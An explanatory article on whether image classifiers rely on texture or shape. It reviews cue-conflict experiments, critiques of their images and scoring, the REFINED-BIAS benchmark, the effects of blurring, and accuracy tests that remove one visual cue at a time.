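# Naming the Features That Vision Models Rely On, Such as Texture and Shape

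## What does it mean to say that a vision model relies on texture or shape?

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". A photograph of a cat contains a cat's outline, fur, a few typical colours and perhaps a sofa, and often more than one of these might be enough for the classifier to return the right label. To find out which one a classifier uses, researchers make pictures in which these features belong to different objects. The best-known example shows the outline of a cat filled with the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant. A classifier should label this picture "cat" if it relies on shape and "elephant" if it relies on texture.

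Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made that picture and gave it to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier and a convolutional neural network (CNN). ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving almost nothing for any cat. For the original photograph, its top prediction had been tabby cat, at 71.1%. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as texture and what "biased towards" means, and both questions require some idea of what happens inside a classifier.

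### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, an image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. A classifier passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous set, and the last layer produces one number per class, called the class score. A final step converts the scores into percentages that sum to 100. A neuron is the unit that computes a single number within a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. A small demonstration network from the Stanford course CS231n runs in a web browser and sorts images into ten classes with 17 layers and 7,000 adjustable numbers, while ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million adjustable numbers.

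A training program feeds the network labelled images and changes the network's adjustable numbers until the right classes get high scores. The procedure doesn't specify which property of an image should raise a score, so if fur is enough to separate the cats from the cars, the network can rely on fur.

The labelled images often come from ImageNet, the collection used for an annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The commonly used version has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, and about 1.3 million training images.

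A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern appears. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to more complex patterns. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* follows one such network from raw pixels to boundaries and curves, and then to neurons that respond to eyes and, crudely, to very small heads.

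*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares, typically 16 pixels wide. In every layer, each square can draw on information from every other square through a mechanism called attention. A vision transformer has to learn most spatial relations from its training images, whereas convolution has the importance of neighbouring pixels built in.

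CLIP learned from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, so that an image and its caption would get similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, a user writes the class names as captions and picks the one whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images.

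The literature uses "feature" in two senses. A visual feature, or cue, is a property of the image, such as stripes. An internal feature is something in the network that responds to such a property. It can be a single neuron or a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, called a "direction".

### Texture, shape, colour and context

Texture is a fine pattern, such as fur or elephant skin, that repeats across a surface and that a viewer can recognise from a small patch. Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape consists of short contours and small parts, such as an ear or a wheel rim, wherever they appear. Colour is the information lost when a photograph is converted to black and white. Context is the background and the other things that tend to appear with the object.

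Research groups define texture and shape differently. For Burgert and colleagues, texture includes repetitive patterns, fine surface detail and "high-frequency" variation, meaning brightness that changes over a few pixels. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture by repetition alone, as a pattern that recurs within patches of several different sizes, as in honeycomb. It defines shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. A single scratch on a car door is texture under the first definition because it is fine detail, but it would have to be local shape under the second because it does not repeat.

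Large, smooth patterns cause the opposite problem. Burgert and colleagues remove texture by smoothing the image, and they check the result by measuring how much fine variation is left. A bold pattern with broad repeats can survive smoothing, and they concede that a viewer may still see texture in the result. Kim and colleagues criticize the earlier work for this. I think most readers would agree that their own definition handles bold patterns better, though it treats irregular fine detail oddly.

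Whether a zebra's stripes count as texture or shape depends partly on the size of the patch being examined. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, treat the stripes as texture, which separates a zebra from a horse, while shape separates a zebra from a car with zebra paint. But every stripe has two edges, and a short edge is a piece of local shape. In *Graph entropies in texture segmentation of images* (2015), a program that divides pictures into regions of uniform texture used a single patch size for the whole zebra. It grouped the stripes on the head and front torso into one region, but on the rear, where the stripes are very thick, it found separate plain black and plain white textures. It did not treat the thin stripes of the foreleg as a continuation of the torso.

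### Encoding, sensitivity, preference and reliance

Even with the definitions fixed, a correct label on an ordinary photograph is weak evidence of how the classifier reached it, because photographs contain many cues that duplicate one another. Ge and colleagues trained separate networks on images reduced to shape, texture or colour. On 12 classes chosen because shape should be enough to identify them, such as vehicles, the shape network scored 90%, but the texture network scored 84% and the colour network 71%.

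"The model uses texture" can therefore mean at least four things. A network *encodes* a visual feature if an observer can identify that feature from the network's activations. It is *sensitive* to the feature if it can use it to classify images, regardless of how it uses other features. It *prefers* the feature if it follows it when another feature indicates a different class, as in the cat with elephant skin. It *relies* on the feature to the extent that its output on ordinary images depends on it, which researchers measure by weakening the feature and recording how much accuracy drops.

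An invented classifier makes the differences concrete. It has to tell elephants from cats, and it has three neurons:

- The texture neuron gives +1 for elephant skin, −1 for cat fur, and 0 if the surface is too distant to make out.
- The outline neuron gives +1 for an elephant's outline, −1 for a cat's, and 0 if there is no outline.
- The colour neuron gives +1 for grey and −1 for ginger.

The classifier then computes

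$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{texture} + 2 \times \text{outline} + 0 \times \text{colour}$$

and answers "elephant" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. At zero it guesses.

The network encodes colour, since we can read it from the third neuron, but a plain grey square scores 0 and the classifier has to guess. A patch of elephant skin scores 3 and an elephant outline scores 2, so the classifier can use either texture or shape. A cat's outline filled with elephant skin scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the classifier answers "elephant".

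In a set of 100 ordinary photographs, half of each animal, the outline is always visible, but only 30 are close enough to show the animal's texture. The classifier gets all 100 right, and it still does when texture is removed, because it can use the outlines. When outlines are removed instead, it gets the 30 close-ups right and guesses on the other 70, getting about 35 of those right, for a total of about 65.

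| Visual feature | Encoded? | Accuracy with this cue alone | Texture–outline conflicts that follow it | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | 50% | – | none |
| Texture | yes | 100% | 100% | none |
| Outline | yes | 100% | 0% | 35 points |

This classifier prefers texture but relies on shape. The last column also depends on which photographs are used. If all 100 were close-ups, removing either texture or outline wouldn't lower accuracy, because the classifier could use the other. Accuracy would fall to chance only if both were removed.

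Real networks can also hold shape information that their classifications often don't follow. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a simple classifier to identify the shape class of conflict images from the activations of ResNet-50. It was correct 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. For AlexNet, an older network, accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. Yet among the conflict images that networks with the same training classified by either shape or texture, the classification matched the shape only 28.4% of the time for ResNet-50 and 37.5% for AlexNet.

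Saying that a model encodes shape or texture is a very weak claim. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), each can be decoded from an untrained AlexNet with more than 60% accuracy, against a chance level of 4.3%. A trained network does not necessarily use what it encodes, either. In a face-recognition network, *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) traced the final decision to only some of the shape and texture features present in a late layer.

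Models with the same preference score can also differ widely in their sensitivity to shape and texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue. Kim and colleagues compare a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right with one that gets 80% and 20% right. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first model can barely recognise anything.

The difference between preference and reliance matters most for the two papers with contradictory titles. Burgert and colleagues argue that a model may favour one cue when cues conflict because that cue is more conspicuous, and may still depend heavily on another cue in natural images. Some later work has adopted this distinction. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a network's answers moved towards shape in conflict images, and describes this as a change of preference, not as proof that the network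 relies less on texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that reliance is also hard to measure, because a large fall in accuracy may mean that the model relies heavily on the altered feature or that the alteration destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the classes.

### Spurious features and the use of a name

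Texture can be a sensible feature to rely on, as when a model uses stripes to tell zebras from horses. Reliance becomes a problem when the feature is *spurious*, meaning that it correlates with a class in the training images but is not a property of the class itself. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the standard example of a classifier that may label a cow on sand as a camel, because photographers find cows in pastures and camels in deserts. The paper also discusses a pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues trained on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The detector had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals.

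Deciding which visual patterns belong to a class takes judgement. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) counts a pattern as core if it is part of the object, like an otter's fur, and as spurious if an image can belong to the class without it. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) had five paid workers judge whether a pattern lay on the main object, on a separate object or in the background, and used the majority answer.

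Statisticians use a different test, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang found very few machine-learning papers that applied it. Researchers instead asked whether a feature was relevant to the task, whether it would generalize to new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it could do harm. The metal token arguably fails all four tests. Savannah behind a zebra is a harder case, because it is not part of the animal, but people also use such context. *Spawrious* (2023) accordingly calls a spurious feature "harmful" only if it can make a model predict the class when the object is absent.

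A person can make these judgements only after finding out what the feature is. Heat maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed to a prediction, did expose the metal token, a distinct object in a corner. A bright patch over a zebra's flank is less helpful, because the model could be using the stripes, the colour or the curve of the belly. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images and tested three kinds of explanation, including heat maps. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest that the model relied on an artefact it did not use.

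If a feature is described as a "metal token in the corner", a radiologist can tell at once that it has no bearing on the lungs. Anyone can also search the training images for the token, by eye or with a model like CLIP that scores images against phrases, and count how often it appears with and without pneumonia. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) builds on the first use, judging relevance from a name. Its classifiers compute their labels from a list of named concepts, and users flag the names that look misleading or unrelated to the class.

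*AnyBottle* (2026) selects a few dozen concepts for a task because nobody can check thousands, and recommends that a person review even those. Even when a concept is named accurately, the classifier may be using it because of an accidental link in the training images, and spotting that takes someone who knows the subject.

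## Which wins when texture and shape point to different answers?

The cat with elephant skin is one of 1,280 pictures that Geirhos and colleagues made to test whether people and networks rely more on texture or shape. When the two cues conflicted, people almost always classified the picture by shape, while four standard convolutional networks mostly classified it by texture. Other groups have since reproduced the result for the older networks, but many newer models follow shape more often than texture, and blurring the pictures is enough to make an older network do the same. Critics have also found faults in the pictures and the scoring.

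### The cue-conflict experiment

The experiment uses 16 classes: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, clock, knife, bottle and keyboard). For each class, the researchers collected ten photographs of an object on a white background and three pictures of its texture. For an animal, the texture was typically a close-up of fur or skin. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its "texture" was a picture crowded with bottles, and the researchers treated other man-made objects similarly. They replaced any picture that one of the four networks misclassified, so if a network later failed to respond to a cue, it wasn't because it couldn't recognise the original picture.

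They then combined the pictures by style transfer, a technique that uses a convolutional network. A program starts from an image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels. The adjustments bring the network's activations closer to those for the object photograph, which preserves the layout of the contours. They also bring the combinations of filters that tend to respond together closer to those for the texture picture. This second match ignores position, so it copies the wrinkles of the elephant's skin but not the elephant's shape.

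Each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape class with a texture class got five images, for a total of 1,280. The researchers left 80 of these out of the scoring because their shape and texture came from the same class and so did not conflict.

Ten people went through the whole set, which took 47 minutes. In each trial they saw a small square to fix their eyes on, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern meant to stop the brain from processing the picture further. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons, and were told there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same pictures, and a program converted their 1,000 ImageNet classes into the 16 broader categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

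The score is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images that the viewer labelled with the shape's class, and $n_{\text{texture}}$ is the number labelled with the texture's class. The calculation excludes images given any other label.

| Viewer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
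| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Shape bias leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) measured ResNet-50 again on the 1,200 conflict images. Its answer matched either the shape or the texture on 67.3% of them, and its shape bias was 22.3%. That comes to about 180 shape answers, 628 texture answers and 392 answers that matched neither.

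Geirhos and colleagues had first tested the networks on simpler pictures, black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people, which would fit a dependence on texture. But they were trained on photographs, which look nothing like edge drawings, and might have failed for that reason alone. The researchers gave the most weight to conflict images because those look more like photographs.

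In control experiments, a very deep network, a very wide one and a very compact one all preferred texture, as did a network trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images. People's answers hardly changed when they were told to ignore the texture, and their shape bias fell only to about 70% when they were told to ignore the shape. The networks' preference was easier to change. A ResNet-50 retrained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings reached a shape bias of 81%, so its architecture does not force it to rely on texture.

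### Transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers choose shape more often than the older convolutional networks do on the same images. Gavrikov and colleagues report a shape bias of 45.4% for a standard vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and about 60% for a CLIP model that uses a transformer to process images. ViT-22B, a Google transformer with 22 billion parameters, reaches 87%.

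CLIP's captions may encourage it to favour shape, since a caption is more likely to mention a cat than its fur, but captions alone are evidently not enough. The version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network scores only about 20%, no better than the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels. Further training on ImageNet labels also lowered one CLIP transformer's score from about 60% to 32.1%. However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of image networks, as measured on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Language may therefore help in some set-ups, but the architecture and the rest of the training matter too.

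Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied models that connect an image network to a large language model and answer questions in words. They showed 19 such models the conflict images with the question "Which option best describes the image?" and a lettered list of the 16 classes. Eighteen of them gave more shape answers than texture answers. Shape scores ranged from 47.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4V, which also refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. When they asked for a short description instead of a letter, 21 of 23 models favoured shape. No model came near the human score of 96%. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are several generations behind the current ones.

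The wording of the question can change a model's shape bias. InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open model, had a shape bias of 68.3% with the neutral question. The researchers had another language model write and revise prompts, giving it the score after each attempt. The resulting prompts produced shape biases from 49% to 72%, with little change in how often InternVL's answer matched either the shape or the texture. The researchers tuned and scored the prompts on the same images, so the range shows how far prompts can shift the bias, and other sensible prompts may shift it less. In general, prompts favoring texture changed the answers more than prompts favoring shape, probably because the models already favored shape by default.

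A model with a shape bias near 60% may assign high probability to the shape on some pictures and to the texture on others, rather than dividing its probability between the two on every picture. Gavrikov and colleagues found this pattern in three models whose internal probabilities they could read. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, for example, put nearly all its probability on a single answer letter, and its two most likely answers were the shape class and the texture class in only 17.7% of cases.

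### Raising the score by blurring

Imagen, a Google model built to generate pictures from text, has the highest score on the conflict images, 99%. Researchers can use such a model as a classifier by checking which class name best helps it remove noise from a picture. Imagen's score encouraged the idea that learning to generate images leads a model to recognize them as people do.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed something more mundane. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, whereas most classifiers receive 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, so it acts as a low-pass filter, one that keeps slow changes in brightness across an image and discards rapid ones. They tried the same thing on an openly available CLIP model, without retraining it:

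| Pictures given to the CLIP model | Shape bias | Accuracy on the wider benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60% | 78% |
| Shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 91% | 75% |
| Blurred (standard deviation 2.5 pixels) | 96% | 72% |
| *People, with unaltered pictures* | *96%* | *72%* |

The wider benchmark has 17 sets of distorted, restyled or simplified pictures. Even a ResNet-101 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs reached a shape bias of 80% with slightly stronger blur, compared with the 29% that Kim and colleagues measured for that architecture on the unaltered pictures.

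The weights of these networks had not changed. Blurring removes much of the texture but leaves the large contours, so the classifier relies on those. A shape-bias score of 96% could therefore mean either that a model makes little use of texture or that its input contains hardly any. Anyone comparing the shape bias of two models first has to check that both receive images at the same resolution.

Blur may also explain part of the gap in shape bias between people and networks. The optics of the eye and the early stages of vision filter out fine detail, and they filter out more of it when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, so the networks got sharper pictures than people did. Wolff and colleagues found that the blur that made the CLIP model most like people was close to the filter that earlier measurements of human vision would predict for that duration. Blurring also made the model's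 mistakes more like people's, which a higher shape bias alone would not explain. Error consistency, which measures how far two viewers err on the same images beyond what chance would produce, rose from 0.28 to 0.37, against an average of 0.43 between people.

Blurring does not account for every difference between generative and ordinary training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the same architecture on the same images, varying only the balance between predicting the label and modelling what images look like. Shape bias rose with the weight given to modelling images, reaching nearly 70%. Their explanation is that a few local patterns may be enough to predict a label, whereas a good model of whole images has to get the overall structure right. The networks worked on images that another network had compressed,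 and this compression could have removed detail. However, a classifier that used the same compression without the generative training did worse, so the compression is unlikely to explain the result.

### Are the pictures fair?

Burgert and colleagues object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background. A convolutional network gathers evidence from every position, so the texture has an advantage because it covers more area than the object. If the object covers 40% of the picture, the texture covers two and a half times as much.

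In a control for the original experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures out along the outline of an object and left the background white. People still preferred shape, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before, as Burgert and colleagues would expect. But the cut-outs also changed the shape cues. Their sharp edge against white makes the outline easier to find, but they lack the object's inner contours, such as the line of a wheel or an eye. Geirhos and colleagues considered these pictures much harder to interpret. The background probably contributed to the networks' texture answers, but this control can't show by how much.

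Burgert and colleagues also argue that the supposed texture carries colour and pieces of contour. For example, after style transfer from a picture crowded with bottles, an elephant may consist partly of small bottle shapes, and a network that answers "bottle" could be recognising those. Such cases are not rare, since eleven of the 16 classes are man-made objects.

Kim and colleagues tested whether style transfer separates shape from texture by comparing classes. If it does, the classes whose shapes networks recognised best in the conflict images should also be the ones they recognised best in silhouettes and edge drawings, and texture recognition should be unrelated to these shape measures. They found that shape recognition was related mostly to recognition of edge drawings and hardly to recognition of silhouettes, while texture recognition was also related to the shape measures. The "shape"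 in a conflict image therefore consists largely of edges, and the "texture" contains some shape. The networks in the original experiment recognised black-and-white photographs as well as coloured ones, so they evidently didn't need colour, but it may still have strengthened the texture cue in the conflict images.

Burgert and colleagues also object that participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. Participants told to ignore shape still gave mostly shape answers, and small icons probably didn't outweigh an explicit instruction. However, these participants used the same icons, so the icons could have contributed. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their own human study, but it contained no conflict images. Repeating the original trials with words in place of icons would show whether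 the icons affected the answers. The networks' results would be unaffected, since the networks were not shown icons.

Kim and colleagues add that one cue is often much easier to see than the other. In one picture of a keyboard covered in elephant skin, the keyboard is almost invisible. When they asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the old images, the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The 96% human preference for shape should therefore be read more cautiously, since in many pictures people may have chosen the shape because they couldn't identify the texture.

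This argument is weaker for the networks. Convolutional networks recognise few of the shapes in these images, and Kim and colleagues treat that as a sign that the images are faulty. But Geirhos and colleagues report this poor use of shape as their finding, and the human results show that most of the shapes were visible.

### Is the score fair?

Converting 1,000 classes to 16 can hide a network's top guess. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose top three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog. If rabbit is not one of the 16 classes, the network's answer is counted as "cat".

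Across convolutional networks, the first choice among all 1,000 classes matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the shorter list, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. The shorter list makes networks look far better at recognising these pictures than they are, but it does not create the preference for texture. ResNet-50's shape bias is about 22% with the shorter list and slightly under 20% with the full one, so using the full list makes the original claim of a texture preference a little stronger.

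The formula itself has a more basic weakness, because it discards how large the two counts were. That is how the weak and the strong model that Kim and colleagues compare can share a score. On the 1,200 conflict images, their answers would be:

| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 96 (8%) | 24 (2%) | 1,080 | 96 / 120 = 80% |
| Strong | 960 (80%) | 240 (20%) | 0 | 960 / 1,200 = 80% |

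For the same reason, a rise in shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that a model has got better at recognising shapes. If the ResNet-50 with 180 shape answers and 628 texture answers lost most of its ability to recognise textures, and its texture answers fell to 180, its shape bias would rise from 22% to 50% even though it still gave only 180 shape answers.

Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory, but at the extreme this damages its performance. When Kim and colleagues reduced the weights of several ResNets from 32 bits down to 2, the networks' shape bias on the conflict images rose as their performance fell. But on a new set of images that tests shape and texture separately, the networks lost the ability to recognise either.

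### Testing the cues separately

That new set is REFINED-BIAS, which Kim and colleagues built to replace the conflict images. It has 6,000 images, 300 in each of 20 classes. Ten of the classes, such as hourglass and clock, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, by texture.

To make a shape image, a program finds the object in a photograph, blurs its interior to suppress the texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, well away from the outline, and rearranges them. People then inspect the images and remove bad ones. Because the shape images and texture images come from different classes, no picture contains a conflict between shape and texture.

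The score uses the full list of classes. A network ranks all of them from most to least likely, and the score depends on how high it ranks the correct one:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

$N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image $i$. If the correct class comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts the second and third images as equally wrong. The researchers compute one sensitivity from the shape images and another from the texture images, and define texture preference as the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

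People find the new images much clearer. Kim and colleagues measured agreement among participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Images | Kappa, shape | Kappa, texture | Human accuracy, shape | Human accuracy, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 | 78% | 42% |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.79 | 99% | 87% |

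Some of the improvement comes from the task. Participants had to find two answers in each of the old images and only one in each of the new ones, from classes the researchers had picked for being distinctive. Still, a kappa of 0.29 means people often disagreed about which texture they were looking at, which is a problem for an experiment about texture.

On the new images, ResNet-50's preference for texture disappears. Kim and colleagues give its texture preference as 0.49, against 0.77 on the conflict images, though their own sensitivities of 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture work out at 0.50. The same calculation for other convolutional networks trained on ImageNet gives a mixed picture:

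| Network | Texture share on conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Texture preference on REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The two older networks in the table still do better with texture, and the others do at least as well with shape. InceptionV3 is evenly balanced between the two, even on the conflict images. Copies of the same architecture can also differ. AlexNet's texture share is 0.74 here but was 0.57 in the original experiment.

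The first and last columns measure different things, so the last is not a corrected version of the first. Kim and colleagues define preference as a ratio of two sensitivities, each measured when the other cue is absent. The invented classifier that sorted elephants from cats could use either cue perfectly on its own, so REFINED-BIAS would give it a texture preference of exactly 0.50, yet its shape bias was zero. Both numbers are correct. ResNet-50 could likewise be about equally able to use either cue but inclined to follow texture when they clash.

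The balance in REFINED-BIAS also depends on the choice of classes. With easier textures or harder outlines, the same network would appear to lean towards texture. Kim and colleagues got mixed results when they included classes without a distinctive shape or texture, and they take this as a reason to leave such classes out. The mixed results are also a reason not to treat a score of 0.50 as inherently neutral.

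### What survives of the original claim

The preference for texture that Geirhos and colleagues reported is real. Two other groups measured a shape bias of about 22% for ResNet-50 on the same images, and the preference remains when the full list of classes is used. People and convolutional networks still differ on the new images. The networks averaged 63% on the texture images and 46% on the shape images, whereas people did better on shape. Some of that difference may have little to do with shape itself, because white contours on black are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs.

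The claim about people is also broadly right, but the gap between 96% and 22% exaggerates how much people differ from the networks. People often couldn't name the textures, and their eyes filtered out some of the detail that the networks received.

"Texture" is the least well-supported word in the claim that convolutional networks prefer texture to shape. The networks classify the conflict images by fine detail from across the whole picture, including colour and small pieces of contour. Blurring confirms that fine detail matters, but it removes all of these except colour at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of texture. The preference is not common to all convolutional networks, since InceptionV3 lacks it and retraining reverses it in ResNet-50. A preference between clashing cues also does not measure how much a network relies on each cue in ordinary photographs.

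## What happens to accuracy when texture, shape or colour is removed?

Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers rely on each visual cue by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and checking how many labels a classifier still got right. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they disrupted local shape by cutting each photograph into small squares and shuffling them. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. However, the shuffling damaged the pictures more than the smoothing did, and a later study that tried to equalize the damage found that networks relied more on texture than on local shape.

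### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppress shape by cutting a photograph 224 pixels wide into a grid and shuffling the pieces. To test global shape, they use a 3 × 3 grid. Each piece is about 75 pixels wide and might hold a dog's whole head, so the animal's outline disappears but many of its parts survive. To test local shape, they use a 6 × 6 grid, where the pieces are about 37 pixels wide and the cuts also run through eyes, ears and wheels.

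The researchers suppress texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of a similar colour. Neighbouring pixels in a patch of fur differ only slightly, so the filter blends them into a flat area. Where a black cat meets a white wall, the filter gives the wall's pixels little weight when it averages the cat's, so the edge stays fairly sharp. They suppress colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

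The score is the relative accuracy:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on original images}}$$

ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of the original images correctly, so a relative accuracy of 28% on the finely shuffled images means it labelled about 26% of them correctly. Guessing among 16 classes would get 6% right.

Twenty people took the same test. The 800 photographs covered 16 everyday classes, with 50 in each, and each photograph came in five versions: the original, two shuffled versions, a filtered one and a grey one. No participant saw more than one version of a photograph, so recognising one version couldn't help with another. As in the cue-conflict experiment, each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds. The participant then clicked on a written class name or on "not clear". Every 100 trials, the researchers told participants to click on a wrong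 class as an attention check, and excluded the trials of those who failed.

To score the networks' answers, a program added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5.

### How much accuracy people and networks keep

| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
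|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Standard vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT, another transformer | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP with a transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

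Fine shuffling lowers every viewer's accuracy most, and removing colour lowers it least. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the modern one was trained for 600 passes through the photographs instead of 100, with the photographs altered much more heavily. This training raises accuracy without local shape from 28% to 62%, so convolution alone can't explain the low accuracy. But modern training isn't always enough. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, both convolutional, also had it and did no better than the basic ResNet-50.

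CLIP comes closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet is slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on captions makes a network rely more on the meaning of a picture and less on low-level detail. But CLIP was also trained on far more images than most of the other models, and DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet labels, not captions, is only three points behind it on local shape.

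The 0.5 threshold makes the networks look worse than they are. An odd-looking picture lowers a network's confidence, and a correct answer that falls below the threshold counts as an error. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the category with the highest probability, ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's from 65% to 75%, almost the same as people's 76%. The ranking of the cues did not change.

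ResNet-50 showed the same order when tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Averaged over the classes, it kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape reduced accuracy more than removing texture in 88% of the classes. Zebra, spider's web, stone wall and guacamole were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, and most of these are still recognisable from a small square of the image. Removing texture reduced accuracy by nearly twice as much as in the 16-class test, probably because telling one dog breed from another takes finer detail than telling a dog from a car. The 80% in the table is therefore partly due to the easy categories.

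Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once, using networks they had trained on ImageNet and then on smaller photograph collections. The networks did best when only shape remained and worse when only texture remained. With only colour left, they recognised almost nothing.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

The project began with satellite pictures, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of the team worked. The researchers wanted to compare models for everyday photographs with models for satellite images. The conflict images only suit everyday objects, whereas filtering and shuffling work on any picture.

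They trained ResNet-50 separately on five collections from each of three fields. Because the collections have different numbers of classes, they adjusted the score for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If a two-class classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, it is doing no better than random guessing. The simple ratio of the two accuracies is still 56%, while the ratio adjusted for chance is zero.

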